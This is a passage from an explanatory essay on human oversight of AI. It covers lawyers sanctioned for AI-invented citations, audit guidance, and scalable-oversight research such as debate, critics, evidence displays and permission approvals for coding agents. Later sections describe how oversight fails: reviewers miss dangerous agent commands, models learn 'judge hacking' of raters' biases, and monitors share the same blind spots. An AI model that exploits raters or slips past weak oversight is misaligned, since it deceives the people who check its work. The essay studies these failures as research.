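The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better AI tools and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem overall. But the latest figures will probably rise, because some cases are added after their quarter ends. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be from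 earlier quarters.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the US entries on 12 October. It counted 587 that involved lawyers, of which 207 were from 2025 and 361 from 2026. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction, since the database also includes warnings. Among the entries with a financial penalty or award of costs, the median was $3,000. Its summaries of the court orders show how widely the consequences vary:

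| Case | Consequence | What counted against the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | $5,000 | "Conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court |
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served | Did not report the problem and blamed an intern |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | $110,204 | Deletion of fake cases while keeping the arguments that relied on them |
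| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | $2,500 | Not being more forthcoming with the court |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | Did not disclose AI use when correcting the filing |

In most of these cases, the outcome depended partly on what the lawyers did after someone noticed the problem. Other countries also impose penalties. A lawyer in Ontario had to pay the provincial regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

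Lawyers have the same duty to check AI output whichever tool they use. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer had used a product from an established legal publisher, and the appeals court said the risk of errors remained. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from legal tools that retrieve real sources. It also reports a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

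Checking the legal authorities cited in a brief would not catch every error. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose brief appealing a murder conviction included false police testimony generated by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The lawyer would have had to compare the brief with the trial record to find that error.

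Lawyers don't face the radiologist's bind when they check citations. A court can sanction a lawyer for citing an invented case in a filing even if the client loses nothing, and no court will punish a lawyer for looking up a case that turns out to be real. The threat of blame is a good way to motivate lawyers to check citations because the check is quick and decisive. It works less well for a legal argument that cites real cases but still harms the client, because spotting the problem takes judgment.

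### Auditors with full responsibility

Audit regulators have also left responsibility with people. In March 2026, Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on generative AI and on "agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* factsheet says that the firm and the partner in charge of an audit "retain full responsibility for audit quality". ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* cites a statement by several British accountancy bodies, which also says that AI does not reduce an accountant's personal responsibility.

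Under the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), a human "in the loop" need not approve every step. With an agentic system, that person may set the goal and review the work at certain control points, so a partner could answer for 200 steps after reviewing five. The partner's position resembles Elish's "crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for the behavior of a system they had little control over. However, an audit partner usually has more control than a radiologist, because the firm chooses the tool and decides where to put the control points. The term better fits a junior auditor running a tool that head office has imposed.

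Reviewers need to be alert to automation bias and competent enough to spot deficiencies, according to a summary of the guidance by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). One commentator, quoted by the accountancy body ICAEW, was disappointed that the guidance covered automation bias in a single paragraph on page 35. He thought the subject deserved much more space because over-reliance could harm professional judgment in the long term.

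In the United States, the warnings have come mainly in speeches, which do not oblige firms to act. In December 2025, George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, said that AI could "erode qualities that go to the core" of being an effective auditor, as NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI* (2025) reports. He had previously worried that technology might remove "necessary friction" from audits, according to CFO Brew (2025), a concern close to the case for cognitive forcing.

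### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them, so the policies make faulty systems seem safe enough to use and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

A requirement for human review can lead a hospital to approve a tool it would otherwise reject. Suppose the hospital will tolerate 3 errors in every 100 cases, and the tool makes 10. Managers approve it because they expect reviewers to catch 8 of the 10, leaving 2. If reviewers catch only 2, then 8 errors remain, and the hospital is running a system it would have rejected had it known.

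The experiments on anchoring and complacency support much of Green's first point. They are also discouraging for the AI Act's clause on awareness, because they provided little evidence that general warnings or training in AI protect people from bad advice.

One reply is that oversight sometimes works. The very experienced readers in the small aneurysm study resisted the AI's false alarms, and screening with AI and radiologists together performed well in the Swedish trial. Green does not want to ban human involvement, but proposes that agencies show evidence that a particular form of oversight works before adopting a system, and then submit their case to public review. The Swedish trial is that kind of evidence, at least for the combination of AI and radiologists as a whole.

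Defenders of oversight can also argue that it does more than catch errors. A patient may want someone who can explain the decision, listen to an objection and change course. An overseer can do this without being good at spotting the machine's mistakes unprompted, because the patient may point them out. This argument is strong in the clinic but weaker for an audit, because investors never see the file.

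Article 14 allows providers to build oversight measures into the system as well as relying on the user. A provider could meet it with a tool that hides its answer until the radiologist has recorded one. A warning in the manual would satisfy only the wording about awareness. The rule's effect on decisions will depend heavily on the technical standards that accompany it, and the EU postponed the rule partly because those standards were delayed. If the standards require providers to test how many planted errors reviewers catch, they will address much of Green's criticism.

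### What a log of questions and answers would prove

When a reviewer accepts an AI recommendation, the record contains almost no evidence of how carefully they checked it. A radiologist who studied the scan for five minutes before agreeing leaves the same record as one who clicked accept without looking. An AI aid that asks the reviewer questions instead could record each answer, when it was given, and which images were open at the time.

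How much such a record proves depends on how much more often a diligent reviewer would produce it than a careless one. This is the same calculation as the weight of evidence for a diagnosis. Suppose a court starts out thinking that a radiologist is equally likely to have been diligent or careless:

| Record | Produced by diligent reviewers | Produced by careless reviewers | Chance that this reviewer was diligent |
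|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted recommendation | 95% | 100% | 49% |
| Specific answer that fits the scan | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The same answer, if a chatbot can write it | 80% | 80% | 50% |

(All the percentages in the middle columns are invented.)

A specific answer is useful evidence of a reviewer's work only while it takes some effort to produce. "Compared with the 2023 scan, no change in the upper left" suggests that the radiologist opened the earlier scan, particularly if the software recorded it being opened, whereas "Considered" suggests very little. If reviewers can have a language model draft their answers, even a detailed log may be evidence only that they had access to the model.

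A log has one advantage over later testimony because the reviewer wrote it before knowing the outcome. After the tumour appears, the radiologist will find it hard to remember honestly what seemed reasonable a year earlier. The log can also show whether the radiologist reached a view before seeing the AI's answer. The mock jurors learned roughly this about the radiologist who read the scan twice, and it made them more lenient. But they took the first reading as fact, and a real plaintiff could argue that it was careless. Nobody seems to have tested how jurors respond to a log of questions and answers.

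Even an accurate log doesn't show that the answers influenced the decision, since auditors who had to complete a formula sometimes worked backwards from the number they wanted.

A log could also protect the reviewer from becoming a crumple zone if it covers the system as well as the person. In the missed-cancer case, the radiologist's 70 seconds on the scan would look less damning if the log also showed the hourly quota, the date of the scanner change and the threshold that nobody had reset. The hospital or vendor will usually decide what the software records, and each has a reason to leave those details out.

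A hospital could test a radiologist's diligence directly by adding old scans, with known answers and planted AI errors, to their ordinary work. If the radiologist caught 14 of 20 planted errors over a year, a court would learn more from that about how they usually work than from a thousand typed answers. The test would still not show whether they looked properly at a particular patient's scan, and the log might be the only evidence of that.

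## What this means for people who supervise more capable AI

A hospital can plant errors in old scans because it already knows what the scans show, but a software engineer usually has no correct answer to check against. Suppose that overnight an AI agent writes 2,000 lines of code that speed up a payment system, using a method the engineer doesn't know and could not have devised. The engineer then has to decide whether to use the code for customers' payments.

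Scalable oversight research looks for ways AI can help people judge work they could not have produced themselves. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of projects on GitHub (a site where programmers store and share code) with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. A scientist may also struggle to judge an AI-written analysis with a plausible graph and a clear conclusion, because repeating the work by hand could take weeks.

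AI developers also depend on such judgments when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those rated highly. If the raters can't tell sound code from code that only looks sound, the model learns to write code that looks sound.

The main methods of oversight correspond to aids that doctors and auditors already use:

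| Method | What the engineer might see | Similar aid in expert review |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict | "Safe to release, 92% confident" | Recommendation |
| Critique | "Line 340 may charge a customer twice if the connection drops" | Flag, with a reason |
| Debate | One model argues that the code is safe, another that it isn't | Evidence for and against |
| Retrieved evidence | Test results, documentation and old bug reports, with no conclusion | Evidence that leaves the judgment to the reviewer |
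| Subtasks | Ten small questions about the code, some with the AI's answers filled in | A mixture of questions and recommendations |

### Critiques and debates

A second model critiques the finished code by listing possible faults. The engineer checks each one, dismisses any the model invented, and then judges the code as a whole. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but also become better critics. The method can therefore keep working as models improve only if their ability to find faults keeps pace with the difficulty of finding them.

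In 2024, McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone. A critic that reports more faults also tends to report more that don't exist. Code with no criticisms may look safer than it is, as a mammogram with no marks may.

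Debate goes further by giving each side an advocate. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In a recent version by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a debate ran as follows:

1. The judge chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic and gave a confidence score.
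2. Two copies of one model each received a statement to defend, one true and one false.
3. Both wrote arguments of up to 100 words at the same time, for three rounds, and could read the earlier rounds.
4. The judge read the whole debate and chose again.

Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges too, while stronger consultants made judges less accurate. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate without a hidden text, it did not consistently beat judges who answered the question on their own. Kenton's result is probably more relevant here, because the engineer can read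 all of the payment code and lacks only the knowledge to understand it.

Carro and colleagues also tested debate without hidden texts. Their human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant, who defended each answer equally often, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is encouraging, but initial accuracy was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judging by the percentages, the debate group also had only 92 judges, so the margin of error is about 10 points. Debate clearly corrected some mistakes, but the judges' final accuracy may have been little better than chance.

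Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not help. When AI models served as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A company that replaces its human judges with a cheaper model therefore can't assume that debate will still help.

People also bring their own biases to a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence seemed more accurate, though there were few judges for each type of reasoning. No type of reasoning protected them from the biases studied.

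### Advice from a model that is usually right

In consultancy experiments, the adviser is wrong half the time, so judges have good reason to be suspicious, but an engineer's agent is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban (an invented language). Participants could question an older GPT model, which they knew was right most of the time. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

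People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. If they had copied its original answers, they would have scored 75%.

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, as in a one-round debate. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong but did not significantly improve their overall score. Cognitive forcing had much the same effect in the meal experiment.

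Each person faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 still got that question right. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out how. In 40, people had got the model to contradict itself or pieced together an answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the model had simply supported the right answer this time. Cross-examining the model therefore seems to have helped people correct about one in five of its wrong answers, which is useful but far from dependable.

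In a second experiment, people researched a model's long answers online, and some of them also had the model's guidance on what to check. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

The researchers also re-examined an optimistic 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, who found that people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. Much of the success might be explained by people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

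### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one of the most thorough comparisons of kinds of help. Their raters judged the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, in realistic conversations. Skilled raters had already established the correct labels.

The AI assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and then gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as the assistant's confidence.

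The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and majority votes among unaided raters were right 80.6% of the time. But the AI did much worse on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. There it scored 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for people. Sending only those sentences to people gives roughly

1,513 correct AI verdicts + 200 correct human verdicts = 1,713 out of 1,918, or 89.3%.

The researchers then tested what to show people on the difficult sentences. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the assistant's work:

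| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. By the break-even formula, such an aid cannot do net harm, however often the AI is wrong. One probable reason for this result is that software had checked that each quotation appeared on the web page, so raters didn't have to trust the assistant about that. Another is that when the AI reached a wrong verdict, the mistake may have been in its reasoning and not in the quotations.

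The two-sided arguments contained twice as much text as any other display, and they may have failed because raters ignored them. The model also had no training in arguing both sides. The failure is therefore weak evidence against debate in general.

Assistance that helps new supervisors may hinder them a few months later. With the quotations and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because raters from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round with more practised raters, the combined system reached 90.3% when the raters had no assistance. Quotations no longer helped these raters significantly, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

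In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at whether people read the evidence. They asked 208 non-experts to assess eight claims each, using an AI system that was wrong about half of them. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

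Explanations made people less likely to check. In the group with no real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups. But this did not significantly change how often people followed wrong advice:

| Explanation | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

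These explanations pointed to particular passages, which may have made mistakes easier to find. People sometimes noticed that an explanation didn't match its source. Those who trusted the system less used the documents more, and one said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

The experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every group had it. Participants also had an unusually easy alternative to following the AI. If they doubted a verdict, they could choose "do more research", whereas the engineer eventually has to release the code or reject it. In the pilot, participants judged each claim only as true or false, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question so that participants would pay attention to the AI.

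Still, about two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, while only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links they were given in earlier studies. The documents here opened in the same window, next to the claim. For the engineer, a failing test that runs at the press of a button should likewise be more useful than a link to the testing manual.

Evidence can also mislead if the system selects only passages that favour one side. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some people treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. An AI system could use plenty of numbers to get bad work approved.

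### Anchoring on a more capable system

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%, mainly because they adopted correct answers. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by only about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

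Xu and colleagues also had the AI split questions into subtasks and leave the uncertain ones to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but didn't help with detecting deception. The subtasks apparently covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI in it was being dishonest. Similarly, someone who answers ten well-chosen questions about the payment code may never consider whether it sends data somewhere it shouldn't.

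Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, followed this up with 416 raters and 3,957 items, including unsafe agent plans and deceptive model behaviour. These were the results, based on the most common answer among three raters:

| Help from AI | Human accuracy overall | Human accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36–37% |
| Three candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
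| Subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Subtasks made people slightly more accurate, but people with help corrected far fewer of the model's wrong answers. That made them much less useful as supervisors, because a company that already has the model's answers benefits only when a supervisor corrects a wrong one. On detailed agent plans that were unsafe, unaided raters were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw candidate answers.

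This looks very much like the anchoring that doctors show, even though the designers had tried to prevent it by putting the three answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. The subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but in one set of questions the AI had already filled in 96% of them.

The researchers did not treat the differences between groups as proven effects of the help. On two sets of questions, the benchmark model could search the web but the assistants couldn't, so raters sometimes saw different answers from the ones used to define "wrong". But the loss appeared with both kinds of help.

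### Approving an agent's actions

The problem of rare misses also applies to people who supervise more capable AI, and it may be worse for them. Claude Code has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve an even higher share. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding project. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

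Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A mammogram reader who sees one missed cancer in thousands of scans has the same problem, but an agent can produce 50 requests in an afternoon.

An automatic check, in which another model examines each command, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and the human testers caught 6 of them. Using both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

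Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own files may be more attentive. The company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users are much more critical of Claude's plans, and reject 39% of them. They may reject many because of taste or a change of mind, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch. But users see each plan once, in ordinary language, before the work starts, and can compare it with what they want. If the plan for the payment system includes "store card numbers to speed up repeat purchases", the engineer can object without understanding any of the code.

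Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of deciding on each command. Watching for trouble depends on what they can see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop provides meaningful oversight only if that person can independently see what happens in it. An engineer who reads only the agent's summary of its work doesn't have that independent view.

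The third likely problem is lost practice, though there is no direct evidence about supervisors. Engineers who spend their days approving code write less of it, and the colonoscopy studies don't settle whether experienced people would lose much skill from this. The Trio experiment suggests that never-skilling may be the greater risk, since the engineers who review AI code in ten years may never have written a large program themselves.

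### Without a useful first opinion

Some remedies from expert review depend on the reviewer already knowing something about the subject. A radiologist can record a grade before seeing the software's, but an engineer who has never worked with the new payment method can only guess, and comparing that guess with the AI's verdict reveals very little. Recchia's participants were also close to guessing, starting at 55% on questions where chance would score 50%. Sending some sentences to people worked in the DeepMind study because people were still better than the AI on those sentences.

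This weakens the case for asking people to answer first, but strengthens the case for help they can verify. An expert might take all day to find the bug at line 340, but if a critic writes a test that charges a pretend customer twice, the engineer can run it and see the result in a minute. Shi and colleagues suggest that as the gap in ability grows, oversight may need evidence, tests and small checkable tasks.

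A person can carry out even a small check wrongly. The engineer could run the test on an old version of the code, for example, and conclude that the bug didn't exist. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes the rate of such errors in its guarantees.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A radiologist may eventually hear about a missed cancer, but if an AI recommends one of two designs for a payment system, the company will build only one, and nobody will learn how the other would have performed. Researchers have a similar problem. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert labels to become harder to obtain as AI improves, and without those labels researchers cannot count how many errors a supervisor caught.

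*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes testing how stable a recommendation is. For the payment system, a supervisor would ask the model to choose between the designs repeatedly, then swap the order of the options or reword the question. The supervisor would then add details, such as a cost limit, and finally ask about related cases, such as a larger company. A supervisor shouldn't rely on a choice that flips when the options are reordered, but one that changes only for larger companies may still be reasonable here.

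In tests of seven models, more stable recommendations tended to be ones that people agreed on independently, and the relationship was significant for six of the models. Instability is therefore a useful warning sign, but a model can also be consistently wrong. If it always overlooks the same security flaw, it will recommend the flawed design however the engineer phrases the question.

### When the helper has the same flaws

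A second AI system is an obvious way to catch the first one's mistakes, unless both make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases in which a specialised judging model was confident but wrong. A panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 of them. (Some of those answers may have been right and the official label wrong, which would make the overlap look worse than it is. But the engineer couldn't tell the difference either.)

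People tend to make different mistakes than models do. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between people's errors and models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two leading models, from Anthropic and Google. If a reviewer could always pick the right answer when either source had it, accuracy would be 78% to 79% for a person and a model, but only 75% for the two models. Nobody can pick that reliably, but the comparison shows that unaided people still contribute something a second model doesn't.

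An AI reviewer that asks questions instead of giving answers can still miss the same flaws as the system that wrote the payment code. If that system doesn't recognise that a dropped connection can cause a double charge, a copy of it probably won't ask about dropped connections. The engineer might answer ten thoughtful questions and feel more confident while the flaw remains. A different model, a human-written checklist or a tool that cuts the connection at random would be less likely to miss the flaw for the same reason.

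The system under review may also get better at winning approval. Mammography software doesn't normally learn to get a radiologist's agreement, but a model trained on human ratings may learn to exploit its raters' biases, which researchers call "judge hacking". Supervisors also need to choose their AI helpers more carefully, because a critic trained on the same ratings may learn to raise only the objections that people like to hear.

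Supervisors may also fall behind the systems they oversee. Engels and colleagues tested several oversight games in 2025 and found that oversight succeeded less often in all of them as the overseen system became stronger, although debate did best for a given gap in ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that AI systems differ from human employees in speed, scale and the volume of their output, which may exceed what people can realistically review. A manager who can read some of ten junior engineers' work each day can read almost none of the work of 1,000 copies of one agent, and a flaw in one copy is probably in the others.

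### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematical proof removes some of this work. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small, well-tested program can check every step, so no one has to follow the argument or trust the system that found it. Engineers can use the same approach to prove that code meets a written specification, which would settle the question about the payment system's unfamiliar method.

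Someone still has to decide whether the specification is right. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list of payments and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. The engineer also has to require that the output contain the same payments as the input.

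Similarly, mathematicians have to check that a formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. That can take expertise, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The engineer is also better placed to judge a specification than 2,000 lines of code, because the specification describes what the payment system is for, and the engineer does have a useful first opinion about that.
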